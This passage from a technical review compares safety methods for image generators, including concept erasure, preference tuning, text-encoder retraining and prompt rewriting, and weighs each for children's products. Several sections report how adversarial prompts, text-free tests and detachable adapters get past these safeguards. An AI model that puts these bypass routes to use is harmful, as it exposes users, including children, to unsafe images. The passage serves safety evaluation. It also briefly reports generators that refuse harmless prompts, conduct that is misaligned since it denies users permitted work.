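| AC (model-based) | 333 | −49% | 402 | −63% |
| ESD (outside the attention layers) | 362 | −44% | 668 | −38% |

A developer can erase a good deal of violence. Eight of the 11 methods with results for both nudity and violence reduced nudity by a larger percentage, but the gap was often small, and AC did better on violence. Erasing violence also usually reduced picture quality slightly more. With Z-Erase, FID rose from 26.3 to 26.5 after erasing nudity and to 27.6 after erasing violence. UCE's low nudity count is misleading because its CLIP score fell from 31.5 to 21.7, so its pictures often no longer matched their prompts.

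The percentages for nudity and violence are not strictly comparable because Jiang and colleagues measured nudity with NudeNet, a detector of exposed body parts, and violence with Q16. Q16 responds to many kinds of harmful content, so some of the 324 remaining detections may not involve violence.

A developer could also erase the visible signs of violence separately. *Safeguard Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Human Feedback Inversion* (2024) includes an experiment on "bleeding", which is much easier to define than violence. But a model that no longer depicts blood can still draw a knight running a sword through a dragon. A fight is a relation between characters who may each be harmless, and Sun and colleagues acknowledge that erasing relations needs further research.

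"Frightening" is probably even harder to erase. ESD can take any word as its target, so a developer could enter "frightening". Training would then move the model away from whatever its original training captions associated with that word, most likely skulls, darkness and horror-film monsters. Few captions would have used it for a badly drawn face, though a face with one eye may frighten a child more than a cartoon skeleton. The main experiments with Z-Erase cover nudity, violence, celebrities, objects, styles and abstract concepts such as colour, but not fear, so they don't show whether this would work.

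Such an erasure could also spoil pictures that children want. In *Push–Pull Attentional Anchoring for Diffusion Concept Erasure*, Chatthee, Sompong and colleagues (2026) describe protecting concepts closely related to the erased one as an unsolved problem. Existing methods may preserve everyday scenes quite well but damage pictures of one celebrity when they erase another. In *GRACE*, Gong, Liang and colleagues (2026) measured how erasing the cartoon dog Snoopy changed pictures of ordinary dogs. The FID between the old and new dog pictures, where lower means less change, was 75 with MACE, 35 with ESD and 25 with their own method. Erasing frightening monsters could easily damage pictures of friendly dragons in a similar way.

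### Testing with adversarial prompts

Erasing one word often leaves its synonyms intact. In *AEGIS*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) measured how much erasing "nudity" with ESD changed the model's noise estimates for four related words. The estimate changed a lot for the closest synonym but hardly at all for the other three. This resembles the example with three numbers, where only the part that a related word shared with the erased word changed.

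Adversarially trained erasure also tries to remove the remaining routes to the concept. During training, software repeatedly searches for an input that still produces the concept, then updates the model to stop that input from producing it. AdvUnlearn, a well-known example, also penalises changes to pictures of harmless subjects. According to *Sparse Autoencoder as a Zero-Shot Classifier for Concept Erasing* (2025), AdvUnlearn resisted adversarial prompts best when it changed the text encoder instead of the image-making network.

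Li and colleagues argue that the training target matters too. AEGIS searches for a target near the centre of a group of related meanings, so that moving away from it weakens the whole group. Using this target in ESD reduced the attack success rate on one test set from 76% to 26%. To protect other pictures, AEGIS adds a penalty of ½‖θ − θ₀‖², where θ and θ₀ are the new and original weights. It applies the penalty only when the erasing update conflicts with keeping the weights where they were. This approach needs no collection of harmless examples.

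Sun and colleagues added adversarial training to their rotation method. Gong and colleagues' method, GRACE, instead keeps the original weights frozen and adds small trained modules. A gate makes these modules act more strongly when the network's activations resemble those for the unwanted concept. GRACE is therefore closer to steering than to erasure. Novello and Tonello warn that anyone who can detach such modules can bypass them, so they suit a hosted model better than an open-weight one.

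The fourth method in this comparison is *VisualErase*, by Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), which trains on edited pictures instead of searching for adversarial inputs. All four papers report attack success rates for nudity:

| Method | Model | Success before erasure | Success after | FID | CLIP score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AEGIS | Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 83–100% | 4–12% | 16.7 → 17.4 | 31.1 → 30.3 |
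| Orthogonal Concept Erasure, with adversarial training | Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 63–98% | 0–1% | 39.7* | 26.3 → 26.1 |
| GRACE | Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 90–92% | 0–42% | 19.3* | 26.7 → 25.4 |
| VisualErase | Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 4–71% | 0–0.1% | 14.0 → 15.5 | 26.6 → 26.6 |

\* Distance from the original model's pictures, so there is no "before" figure.

Each range runs from the lowest to the highest result across a paper's test sets, which differ between papers. GRACE's results depended heavily on the test set. It reduced the rate from 89.5% to zero on Ring-A-Bell, a widely used set of adversarial prompts, but only from 92% to 41.5% on a stronger test. A developer who had used only Ring-A-Bell might have thought the problem was solved. Without adversarial training, Sun and colleagues' method still allowed 5% to 12%.

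Results differ between papers even for the same method and test set. After ESD had erased nudity, Li and colleagues measured an attack success rate of 70% on Ring-A-Bell, Xiang and colleagues 20%, and Gong and colleagues 12%. They used different judges and, in Gong and colleagues' case, a slightly different model. AdvUnlearn's results vary even more. Li and colleagues measured attack success rates of 60% to 80%, while Sun and colleagues measured zero on both their adversarial sets. Li and colleagues had every method change only the image-making network, which ruled out the best version of AdvUnlearn, the one that changes the text encoder.

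Most of these tests used old models. Gong and colleagues tested GRACE on newer ones, but only with ordinary prompts. It reduced the nudity rate from 32% to 11% on SDXL and from 30% to 13% on FLUX.1-schnell. On Z-Image Turbo, attacks succeeded 25% to 43% of the time against Z-Erase, compared with 82% to 97% against the original model. This suggests the near-zero results for Stable Diffusion 1.4 may not carry over to the models developers would choose today.

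None of these adversarial results covers violent or frightening images. Sun and colleagues used the I2P prompts, which include violent ones, but their detector checked only for sexual content. An erased model with excellent scores for blocking nudity could therefore still be easy to prompt into generating images of a massacre.

### What the model still knows

Later evidence contradicts the 2023 claim by Gandikota and colleagues that nobody could get around their erasure, even with access to the weights. Further training can restore an erased concept, and Xiang and colleagues found that the model may be able to draw it even without further training. They tested whether the image-making network could still produce the concept without any text input.

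For nudity, the success rate on this test was 42% with the original Stable Diffusion 1.4 and practically unchanged, at between 39% and 48%, after erasure by eight earlier methods. With STEREO, an adversarially trained method, the rate was at most 1.1% on the tests with prompts or other text inputs but 47.5% on the one without text. For a celebrity's face, the rate with STEREO was zero on all six text-based tests and 94% on the test without text.

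The earlier methods seem to have broken the link between the words and the concept without removing the visual knowledge. That may be enough for a child using a hosted app, but it is much weaker protection for an open-weight model.

VisualErase tries to remove the visual knowledge with pairs of pictures. One picture in each pair shows the concept, and the other is an edited copy without it. For nudity, the researchers used 109 pairs in which the second picture shows the same person and scene with clothes added. The program adds noise to the original picture z_src to get z_t, and trains the model to remove that noise in a way that leads to the edited picture z_ref. The target for the noise estimate is

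target = (z_t − α_t · z_ref) / σ_t

where α_t and σ_t are the amounts of picture and noise at step t. If one number is 0.5 in the original and 0.2 in the edited copy, with α_t = 0.8, σ_t = 0.6 and a noise value of 1, then z_t = 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 1 = 1.0. The target is (1.0 − 0.8 × 0.2) / 0.6 = 1.4. Subtracting that much noise gives (1.0 − 0.6 × 1.4) / 0.8 = 0.2, the value in the edited copy.

The model has to meet this target both with the picture's prompt and with an empty prompt, whereas ESD trains only with the concept as the prompt. To see how much this matters, Xiang and colleagues erased Van Gogh's style with different parts of the method. Training only with the prompt left a 66% success rate on the test without text. Training only with the empty prompt left 2%, and using both left 0%. But FID had risen from 14.0 to 22.0, so they added a third term that keeps the model's estimates for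 the edited pictures close to the original model's. This lowered FID to 14.7.

For nudity, VisualErase reduced the success rate on the test without text from 42% to zero. This result should be treated with some caution because members of the same team had developed the test, although they didn't use its outputs in training. The erased model also sometimes produces a blurred patch instead of clothes, as in a censored photograph, which would look odd in a picture for a child.

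Using image pairs may matter more for children's products than the nudity result. An edited picture can show a friendly version of a monster, whereas a word such as "frightening" gives the model only something to avoid. Xiang and colleagues didn't try this, and someone would still have to judge whether the edited monsters were suitable for children.

### Mistakes by the nudity detector

Many published erasure scores depend on NudeNet, and Xiang and colleagues found that it often flags pictures with no explicit nudity. On one adversarial test, it flagged 36 of VisualErase's 118 cases (31%), while a stricter judge flagged none. The false alarms included blurred patches, men's bare chests, clothed people, puppets and armour.

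The stricter judge asks LlavaGuard two questions, one about visible anatomy and one about the picture as a whole. To count a picture, it needs a positive answer to both, plus either a very confident answer about anatomy or a confident detection by NudeNet. On 83 pictures with known labels, it raised no false alarms but missed 4 of the 19 explicit ones. Its scores are therefore probably somewhat too low, just as NudeNet's are too high:

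| Method | Standard prompts: NudeNet | Standard prompts: stricter judge | Test without text: NudeNet | Test without text: stricter judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 94.1% | 35.6% | 100% | 42.4% |
| ESD | 21.2% | 2.5% | 86.4% | 39.0% |
| UCE | 24.6% | 0% | 97.5% | 41.5% |
| STEREO | 3.4% | 0% | 97.5% | 47.5% |
| VisualErase | 1.7% | 0% | 19.5% | 0% |

Published failure rates based on NudeNet may therefore be much too high, but so may the rates for the original models. On standard prompts, ESD's reduction is 77% when measured by NudeNet and 93% when measured by the stricter judge, so NudeNet can make erasure look less effective than it is. It can also count a picture as a failure when the method has successfully blurred the nudity. The size of the error in other papers is uncertain, partly because their thresholds differ. Xiang and colleagues set NudeNet's threshold at 0.45,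 which flags more pictures than the 0.6 used by Jiang and colleagues and by Sun and colleagues.

The choice of judge also affects which method appears best. On the test with the 36 false alarms, VisualErase ranked behind AdvUnlearn, STEREO and another method, SalUn, when NudeNet was the judge. With the stricter judge, all four scored below 1%. The team that designed the stricter judge had an interest in the outcome, though the judge was not given the name of the model that had made each picture.

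Neither judge uses a standard suited to young children. The stricter one does not flag underwear or suggestive poses, which many parents would not want an image generator to show a six-year-old. NudeNet might catch more such images, but it might also reject the knight because of his armour.

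## AlignGuard: fine-tuning on pairs of safe and unsafe images

Concept erasure mostly trains a model to stop drawing something, while preference tuning also gives it an example of what to draw instead. Developers first used preference tuning on language models, with two answers to the same question and a label for the better one. *AlignGuard* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) applied it to image safety, using pairs of one safe and one unsafe image. The paper first appeared in December 2024 as *SafetyDPO* and was renamed in 2025.

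### Making the pairs

AlignGuard starts from a language model's list of 723 unsafe concepts in seven categories. For each concept, a language model writes short captions of scenes that include it, then rewrites each caption to remove the harm. The image generator to be tuned draws both versions. The researchers made 23,690 pairs this way, a collection they call CoProV2, and set aside 8,000 for testing.

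According to the supplement to *AlignGuard* (2025), the instruction for rewriting captions is to make them very positive, even if the result means the opposite of the original. If the first caption is "a knight fights a dragon", the second might be "a knight and a dragon share a cake". The two pictures match less closely than VisualErase's edited pairs.

AlignGuard always treats the second picture in a pair as the better one, so nobody has to label the pictures. This saves work but lets mistakes through. Q16 and NudeNet flagged only about half of the pictures that Stable Diffusion 1.5 generated from the unsafe test captions, so many pairs may compare two fairly harmless pictures. The preferred picture can also have faults, such as a knight with only one eye, which the training then favours.

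### What one pair teaches

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) turns each pair into a training signal by comparing the model in training with a frozen copy of the original:

loss(p) = −log σ(−β · [D(x⁺, p) − D(x⁻, p)])

D(x, p) = E_θ(x, p) − E_ref(x, p)

Here x⁺ is the preferred picture, x⁻ is the other one and p is the prompt. E is a model's error in estimating the noise added to a picture, so D is negative if training has improved the model's estimates for that picture. The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z) converts any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β, which AlignGuard sets to 5,000, controls how much small differences count.

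At the start the two copies are identical, so both values of D are zero and the loss is −log 0.5, or about 0.69. Suppose that after some training the error has fallen by 0.0001 for the cake picture and risen by 0.0002 for the fight. The brackets then contain −0.0003, which gives σ(1.5) ≈ 0.82 and a loss of 0.20. If the errors had moved the other way by the same amounts, the loss would be 1.70. The loss depends only on the difference between the two changes in error, so it can also fall if the model gets worse at both pictures but gets worse at the fight faster, which is one way preference tuning could damage quality.

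AlignGuard uses each pair twice, once with each caption, and adds the two losses. The cake picture is preferred both times. The first loss teaches the model to draw the cake when asked for the fight, and the second teaches it to keep drawing the cake when asked for the cake. Without the second loss, the unsafe rate on the CoProV2 test captions rose from 7% to 16%, and the CLIP score on harmless captions fell from 32.3 to 30.8.

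From thousands of pairs, the model learns to keep much of the scene and replace the harmful part with something pleasant. Erased Stable Diffusion only pushes the picture away from "fighting", so it might show a knight and a dragon standing apart, or no dragon at all.

Liu and colleagues also tried to teach the model a kind of refusal by changing the preferred picture for unsafe captions. The unsafe rate was 21% with a plain black image and 16% with a warning sign laid over the unsafe picture, compared with 7% with the matched safe picture. The warning sign may have done worse than the matched safe picture because parts of the unsafe picture remained visible behind it, so the training still rewarded drawing them.

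### Seven adapters merged into one

Liu and colleagues found that results got worse as they added more concepts to a single round of training. Whether an image should include something also often depends on context. For example, a knife is appropriate in a kitchen but not in a scene of harassment. The researchers therefore trained a separate adapter for each category.

The adapters use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which keeps the original weights W fixed and learns a small correction ΔW, the product of two thin matrices, to give new weights W′ = W + ΔW. For a matrix of 768 by 768 weights, AlignGuard would train 2 × 768 × 4 = 6,144 numbers instead of 589,824. Each adapter took about two hours to train on one graphics processor for the older models and 18 hours for the larger SDXL.

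Running seven adapters at once can make them interfere with one another, so the researchers merged them with a method they call Co-Merge. The software runs 100 unsafe prompts through each adapter and records which one responds most strongly at each position in the network. If the violence adapter wins most often at one position, the merged adapter copies that part from it. These are the unsafe rates for Stable Diffusion 1.5 on the CoProV2 test captions:

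| Category | Original model | Adapter for that category | Merged adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate | 49% | 11% | 6% |
| Harassment | 48% | 16% | 6% |
| Violence | 54% | 16% | 9% |
| Self-harm | 59% | 25% | 7% |
| Sexual | 54% | 16% | 7% |
| Shocking | 52% | 19% | 8% |
| Illegal activity | 44% | 12% | 4% |

The categories overlap a lot. The adapter for hate cut the violence rate to 19%, nearly as low as the violence adapter did, perhaps because blood and angry faces appear in several categories. A single adapter trained on all the categories left rates between 16% and 22% in each. Simply averaging the seven adapters gave 14% overall, compared with 7% for Co-Merge.

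Increasing the adapters' rank (the number of columns in the thin matrix) from 4 to 8 lowered the overall unsafe rate from 7% to 3% but raised FID from 71.0 to 73.4. Liu and colleagues preferred rank 4 as a compromise, but a children's product might well choose rank 8.

### How well it worked

The researchers tuned three base models. They also tested on I2P and on Unsafe Diffusion, another collection of prompts written by people, neither of which they had used for training. FID and CLIP scores come from 3,000 ordinary captions:

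| Model and method | CoProV2 | I2P | Unsafe Diffusion | FID | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 51% | 36% | 52% | 69.8 | 33.5 |
| with Safe Latent Diffusion | 27% | 19% | 30% | 71.5 | 32.2 |
| with ESD | 22% | 25% | 21% | 73.0 | 29.6 |
| with UCE | 33% | 30% | 38% | 72.0 | 32.0 |
| with AlignGuard | 7% | 11% | 16% | 71.0 | 32.3 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 51% | 35% | 55% | 70.5 | 35.0 |
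| with AlignGuard | 12% | 12% | 17% | 72.0 | 34.1 |
| SDXL | 49% | 31% | 47% | 68.9 | 35.6 |
| with AlignGuard | 9% | 8% | 11% | 75.2 | 34.7 |

AlignGuard's lead over the other methods is partly due to the test set-up. Safe Latent Diffusion ran at its medium setting, although its max setting had reached 9% on I2P in Schramowski and colleagues' own tests. The erasure methods received only the seven category names. When the researchers gave them all 723 concepts, their images degraded badly, and UCE's CLIP score dropped to 3.1. This supports the claim that preference tuning works better for a long list of concepts, which matters for a children's product because many different things can make a picture unsuitable.

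AlignGuard also seems to work on unsafe concepts that were not in its training list. On 8,000 prompts about 200 such concepts, the share of Stable Diffusion 1.5's images that were unsafe fell from 41% to 6%.

On four sets of adversarial prompts, AlignGuard lowered the unsafe rate from 43–67% to 7–12%, while ESD lowered it to 21–43%. This was a fairly mild test. With two of the sets, the original model produced unsafe images less often than it did with ordinary unsafe captions (51%). The researchers also built all four sets from CoProV2 test captions, which resemble the training data.

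*SafeDiffusion-R1* (Kumar, Deria and colleagues, 2026) reports a smaller reduction in unsafe images from AlignGuard than Liu and colleagues found. On I2P's violent prompts, it lists an unsafe rate of 32% for AlignGuard, against 46% for the original Stable Diffusion 1.4. In Liu and colleagues' own test on violent I2P prompts, the rate fell from 25% to 6%. The later paper also gives AlignGuard an overall rate of 20%, which is hard to trust because it is lower than all five category rates the paper lists.

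The same paper reports 425 detections of exposed body parts for AlignGuard on Stable Diffusion 2.1, compared with 121 for ESD on version 1.4, but 289 of the 425 were feet, bellies and armpits. The two papers' disagreement over violence is more worrying for a children's product, and neither paper explains it.

For an open-weight release, Liu and colleagues recommend merging the adapter into the model's weights and publishing only the merged weights, so that users can't easily remove it. Further training can still weaken the adapter's effect, as it weakened the effect of filtered data.

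### Changing only the text encoder

Another group of methods changes the text encoder instead of the image-making network, so that an unsafe prompt produces numbers close to those of a safe one. One of these, the SafeCLIP encoder that Friedrich and colleagues tested, learned from fixed pairs of captions, many of them badly matched. In one pair, the unsafe caption described a gun on a table next to a child, and the safe one described a cake on a table next to some fruit. In *SafeR-CLIP*, Yousaf, Fioresi and colleagues (2025) instead search the whole collection for the safe caption closest in meaning to each unsafe one. For the gun caption, they found one describing a child sitting at a table with some food.

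The training compares an unsafe caption's CLIP similarity to two pictures, one unsafe and one safe:

loss = log(1 + exp(s_unsafe − s_safe))

If the caption has a similarity of 0.8 to the unsafe picture and 0.5 to the safe one, the loss is 0.85. If training changes these to 0.3 and 0.7, the loss falls to 0.51. Other terms keep safe captions near their original positions.

The researchers put the new encoder into Stable Diffusion 1.4 and ran the I2P prompts. NudeNet judged the sexual category and Q16 the others:

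| Category | Original encoder | SafeR-CLIP | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual | 24.6% | 1.4% | −94% |
| Shocking | 52.1% | 21.2% | −59% |
| Self-harm | 40.4% | 18.0% | −55% |
| Hate | 37.2% | 17.0% | −54% |
| Violence | 40.1% | 18.9% | −53% |
| Illegal activity | 32.9% | 17.5% | −47% |
| Harassment | 32.5% | 18.0% | −45% |
| Average | 37.1% | 16.0% | −57% |

Violence again fell much less than sexual content, although some of what remains is probably false alarms from Q16. A plain negative prompt, which needs no training, did better on average, at 12.3%. Combining it with SafeR-CLIP lowered the average only to 11.9%.

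The new encoder also made the model worse at following harmless prompts. In *The Illusion of High Utility in Safety Alignment of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, Yousaf, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) tested this with TIFA, in which another model answers questions about each picture, such as how many dogs it shows. The original Stable Diffusion 1.4 scored 76.3 and the SafeR-CLIP version scored 60.7. On another test, with prompts that name two objects, the share of correct pictures fell from 35% to 9%, so a child who asks for a knight and a dragon would often get only one of them, or neither.

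Several of these researchers had worked on SafeR-CLIP, which makes their criticism of it more convincing. They found that safety training tends to push the encoder's outputs closer together, so different prompts become harder to tell apart. Their remedy, SAGE, measures the spread S of the outputs for a batch of harmless prompts, defined as their average squared distance from the batch's mean. If the spread shrinks, SAGE adds a penalty of max(0, S_original − S_new). It adds a second penalty if the outputs for prompts with similar meanings move apart.

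With SAGE, the TIFA score was 75.4. Adversarial prompts for sexual content succeeded 1.2% of the time on average, compared with 35.1% for SafeR-CLIP and 67.6% for the original model. The researchers trained and tested SAGE's safety only on sexual content, so it may do little to prevent violent or frightening pictures.

AlignGuard doesn't change the text encoder, so it can't squeeze the encoder's outputs in this way. But Liu and colleagues measured quality mainly with FID and CLIP scores, which can miss a wrong colour or a missing character. In their small study, 23 volunteers thought AlignGuard's pictures followed safe prompts slightly better than the original model's.

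### Offensive words inside pictures

Newer generators can write legible words on signs, shirts and book covers, including insults and slurs. *Beautiful Images, Toxic Words* (Kumar, Blanchard and colleagues, AAAI 2026) tested this with 437 offensive words and 218 harmless scenes, such as a panda holding a sign. All four models tested, including Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX, drew the words.

Safeguards designed for pictures mostly missed those containing offensive words. Stable Diffusion's safety filter caught 27% to 46% of them, depending on the model. Software that read the lettering and then checked it for offensive language caught 50% to 91%, but it often failed when the generator had misspelled a word that people could still recognise.

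Existing ways of changing the model damaged all writing in the images, not just the offensive words. The researchers measured this damage by counting how many letters had to change to turn the drawn word into the intended one. AURA, a method that weakens the parts of a network that respond to offensive language, raised this number by 2.6 for offensive words and 2.2 for harmless ones. SafeCLIP had a similar problem.

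Kumar, Blanchard and colleagues instead made pairs of pictures that were nearly identical except for one word. They trained the model to draw the harmless version when the prompt contained the offensive word. Earlier research had found that only a few attention layers control lettering, so the team tuned just those. On Stable Diffusion 3, this raised the number of wrong letters in offensive words by 3.6, compared with 0.5 when they tuned all the attention layers of that type.

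People recognised the offensive words in 79% of pictures before the tuning and 27% afterwards. For misspelled offensive words, the figure fell from 76% to 11%. But the share of harmless words that people could read also fell, from 83% to 55%.

That is a serious problem for stickers and storybooks. Children often want their name on a sticker, and a misspelling spoils it. An offensive word would be worse, and a child too young to read it might put the sticker on a school bag. A nudity check would also pass a picture of a smiling panda holding a written slur.

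A hosted children's product has simpler options than tuning, which matters more for open-weight models. A text classifier flagged every offensive word on the researchers' list when the word appeared in the prompt, but such checks miss words that are offensive only in certain pictures. The product could also have the model draw pictures without lettering, then add approved words in an ordinary font.

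### Preferences that depend on age

No published preference or reward tuning from 2026 appears to aim at pictures suitable for a particular age. The new work concerns general safety. *SafeDiffusion-R1*, for example, replaces fixed pairs with rewards for pictures that the model draws during training. The reward is the similarity between a picture and its prompt, but for unsafe prompts the software first shifts the prompt's meaning towards safe descriptions. It then compares each picture with others from the same prompt:

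A = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

If four pictures score 0.20, 0.22, 0.24 and 0.30, the last has A ≈ 1.6, and training makes similar pictures more likely. Although most of the unsafe training prompts concerned nudity, the unsafe rate for violence on I2P fell from 46% to 17%. A version that penalised unsafe content without rewarding safe descriptions had fewer nudity detections (15 instead of 31) but a higher overall unsafe rate (33% instead of 18%). As with AlignGuard's black images, training worked better when the model was given a suitable target.

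*Personalized Safety Alignment for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025) is the closest work to age-specific tuning. It adds user profiles to DPO. Each profile lists banned and allowed concepts, so the same picture can be preferred for one user and rejected for another. A developer could presumably write one profile for four-year-olds and another for ten-year-olds, and a single model could then draw a gentler dragon for the younger group.

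Someone would still have to supply the preferences. *GuardPaint* (2026), a system that repaints unsafe parts of a picture, uses training methods that need only a safe or unsafe label for each picture, which is easier to collect than matched pairs. But pairs may work better for frightening content, because a parent who can't define "frightening" can probably say which of two dragons is better for a six-year-old. Since parents tend to underestimate what frightens their children, a developer would need to check those choices against how children react.

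## SPOT: rewriting prompts to suit young children

AlignGuard trains a generator to draw a cake instead of a fight. Prompt rewriting can produce much the same picture by having a language model write the cake into the prompt before the generator receives it. This doesn't change the generator, so it works even with a hosted model whose weights are private. Unlike Imagination Tool's style words, the change to the prompt depends on the request.

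*SPOT* (Lee, Yoon and Kang, 2026) presents a rewriting system as a general safety method, but its instructions, printed in an appendix, suit a children's product unusually well. The rewriter must replace sexual content, gore, weapons used against people, and "horror-like elements" such as ghosts, demons, haunted settings and eerie faces. The new prompt must describe a bright, cheerful scene "suitable even for very young children", and this rule takes priority over keeping the original atmosphere. Where possible, the rewriter keeps the main subjects, the number of people and objects, the type of background and the artistic style.

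Another model checks the finished picture. Its instructions tell it to pass only content suitable for "a children's picture book", with no fear, anger, conflict, threat or suffering, and to reject anything doubtful. Many real picture books would fail this test, which rules out the wolf in *Little Red Riding Hood*, for example.

### From request to picture

SPOT starts by scoring how unsafe a prompt is. The program asks a language model to choose between A (safe) and B (unsafe), then compares the probabilities that the model gives the two letters:

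u = p_B / (p_A + p_B)

With probabilities of 0.72 for A and 0.18 for B, u is 0.2. The default tolerance, τ, is only 0.05.

The language model also proposes 16 rewrites. The program calculates a cost for each of them and for the current prompt:

J = d + 20 · max(0, u − τ)

Here d measures how far a candidate's meaning is from that of the original request. It is the angle, in radians, between the lists of numbers that represent the two texts. The program keeps the candidate with the lowest score and repeats the search up to three times, stopping early if the score falls within the tolerance.

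Suppose a child asks for a haunted house. With invented scores, the candidates might compare like this:

| Candidate | d | u | J |
|---|---|---|---|
| a haunted house on a hill at night | 0 | 0.60 | 11.0 |
| an old house on a hill at night | 0.4 | 0.12 | 1.8 |
| a friendly, colourful house on a sunny hill | 0.8 | 0.04 | 0.8 |
| a bowl of fruit on a table | 1.4 | 0.01 | 1.4 |

SPOT chooses the friendly house because it has the lowest cost. If the original prompt had scored 0.05 or less, its cost would have been zero and SPOT would have left it unchanged, so SPOT needs no separate filter to decide when to rewrite. The factor of 20 gives safety a heavy weight. Since d can't exceed 3.14, a candidate that scores above about 0.21 always loses to one that scores 0.05 or less, even if the safer one is unrelated to the request.

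The generator then draws the friendly house, and the checker scores the picture in the same way. If the score is above 0.05, SPOT starts again with new rewrites. After a fixed number of failed attempts, it returns the last picture anyway, which happened for 3.6% of prompts in Lee and colleagues' tests. A children's product should surely withhold that picture or show a stored one instead.

### What happens to the haunted house

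The child gets a picture instead of a refusal, and it still shows a house on a hill. But it loses the darkness and any hint of a ghost, which may have been the point of the request. The change probably suits a four-year-old, but an eight-year-old making a Halloween card wants it to be a little scary, and the BBFC's PG rating would allow that. A smiling ghost in the window might have satisfied both children, but SPOT's instructions list ghosts among the things to replace.

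Raising the tolerance (τ) for older children wouldn't solve this. In Lee and colleagues' examples, a higher τ brought back stronger sexual and violent content, because τ covers every kind of risk. A product for several age groups would need different instructions for each group, or separate scores for fear and nudity.

### How far the pictures have to move

Lee and colleagues also ask how much a safeguard has to change a generator's output. Since pictures vary from run to run, they compare the whole range before and after the safeguard. Their measure is total variation:

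TV(G, G*) = max over A of |G(A) − G*(A)|

A is any set of pictures, such as all those with a ghost. G*(A) is the probability that the original generator produces a picture in that set, and G(A) is the same probability with the safeguard. If ghosts appear in 30% of pictures without the safeguard and 10% with it, the total variation is at least 0.2. It is 0 if the safeguard changes nothing and 1 if the two versions have no pictures in common.

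Let r be the average risk score of the pictures for one prompt, on a scale from 0 to 1. The average can't fall by more than the total variation:

r(G) ≥ r(G*) − TV(G, G*)

To bring the risk down to τ, a safeguard therefore needs

TV(G, G*) ≥ max(0, r(G*) − τ)

Suppose 60 of every 100 pictures of haunted houses are unsuitable and the target is at most 5. At least 55 of the pictures then have to change, while the other 45 could stay as they were. If a prompt already meets the target, none of its pictures need to change, which is the argument for rewriting only risky prompts.

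The theorem, which Lee and colleagues call "intentionally elementary", applies to any safeguard. It gives only the minimum change needed, and rewriting usually changes much more. Moving the house into the sunshine changes almost all the pictures, not just 55%. Redrawing the original prompt until a picture passes would stay close to the minimum, because it leaves suitable pictures unchanged, but it could take a long time. On 1,000 unsafe prompts, SPOT's checker passed only 4.4% of the pictures generated without rewriting, or about one in 23.

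Total variation also ignores how much each picture changes. Replacing a haunted house with a friendly house can count the same as replacing it with a bowl of fruit. Preserving the child's idea depends on d and the rewriter's instructions, and the theorem guarantees nothing about either.

### Earlier rewriters

Wu, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Prompt Optimizer for Safe Text-to-Image Generation*, introduced a rewriter called POSI. GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote safer versions of 3,390 unsafe prompts, and a smaller language model learned from the pairs. The researchers then trained it by trial and error with this reward:

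reward = 5 · (1 − q) + min(0.31, s) − penalty

Here q is Q16's confidence that the resulting picture is inappropriate, and s is the CLIP similarity between the picture and the rewritten prompt. The penalty discourages the model from drifting far from what it learned from the pairs. On 300 I2P prompts, training on the pairs cut Stable Diffusion 1.4's unsafe rate from 49% to 38%, and the trial-and-error stage cut it to 24%.

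The reward does little to keep the new prompt close to the user's. Safety can earn up to 5 points, but matching the picture to the prompt earns at most 0.31, and the picture is compared with the new prompt rather than the user's. A rewriter that turned a haunted house into a bowl of fruit would lose few points, as long as the picture showed fruit. Wu and colleagues used the new prompt for this comparison because it made training more stable. The training pairs also contained only unsafe prompts, so the model had little chance to learn when to leave a prompt alone.

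*Iterative Prompt Refinement for Safer Text-to-Image Generation* (Jeon, Oh and colleagues, September 2025) introduces IPR, which uses a model that processes both images and text. After each picture, the model either keeps it or rewrites the prompt and tries again. The reward compares the new picture with the user's original request and adds a bonus for keeping a picture that needs no change. On the same 300 prompts, the unsafe rate was 18% after one round and 13% after three. The match with the original request was about as good as POSI's after one round but somewhat worse after three.

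Checking the generated picture also helps when safety isn't the aim. *Seeing is Believing* (2026) describes rewritten prompts that read well but produce impossible scenes, such as floating objects, and uses a test picture to find and correct these mistakes.

*Value-Aligned Prompt Moderation via Zero-Shot Agentic Rewriting for Safe Image Generation* (2025) describes VALOR, which detects the kind of risk in a prompt and gives a language model instructions suited to that risk. VALOR's list of things to remove also includes horror. SPOT saves time over IPR and VALOR by comparing many rewrites as text and generating an image only from the best one.

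### Results

Lee and colleagues compared these rewriters on Stable Diffusion 1.5, using the same three sets of unsafe prompts as AlignGuard's tests. Q16 and NudeNet judged the pictures. FID and the share of unchanged prompts come from 3,000 ordinary captions:

| Method | CoProV2 | I2P | Unsafe Diffusion | FID | Harmless prompts unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safeguard | 51% | 36% | 52% | 32.3 | – |
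| AlignGuard | 7% | 11% | 16% | 38.8 | – |
| POSI | 16% | 15% | 19% | 34.3 | 25.9% |
| VALOR | 16% | 18% | 18% | 32.6 | 92.4% |
| IPR | 8% | 8% | 9% | 37.8 | 54.9% |
| SPOT | 4% | 6% | 4% | 32.5 | 97.7% |

SPOT changed 69 of the 3,000 harmless prompts, while POSI changed more than 2,200. Needless changes would probably be more common in a children's product, because these prompts were everyday captions and children ask for friendly ghosts and monsters.

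Rewriting harmless prompts can also fail to prevent refusals. *OVERT* (2025) tested whether it could get such prompts past generators that refuse too readily. Rewriting reduced refusals somewhat, but the new prompts often lost the original meaning, and some generators still refused more than 40% of them.

SPOT hardly changed FID, which is believable because it left most of the prompts unchanged. FID can miss the kind of damage that Yousaf and colleagues found in retrained text encoders, but SPOT can't cause that damage when it leaves a prompt unchanged. However, Lee and colleagues measured picture quality only on harmless prompts. For unsafe prompts, they show examples but don't measure how often the pictures kept the right characters, or the right number of them.

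Part of SPOT's lead in safety probably comes from its stricter instructions rather than its search method, since the other systems weren't designed to produce pictures suitable for toddlers. The judges didn't apply that standard either. They flagged only 51% of the unprotected generator's CoProV2 pictures, whereas SPOT's checker rejected over 95% in the test of 1,000 prompts. An unsafe rate of 4% therefore doesn't mean the other 96% would suit a four-year-old. No people rated the pictures, and the researchers ran the main comparison only once because repeating it would have cost too much.

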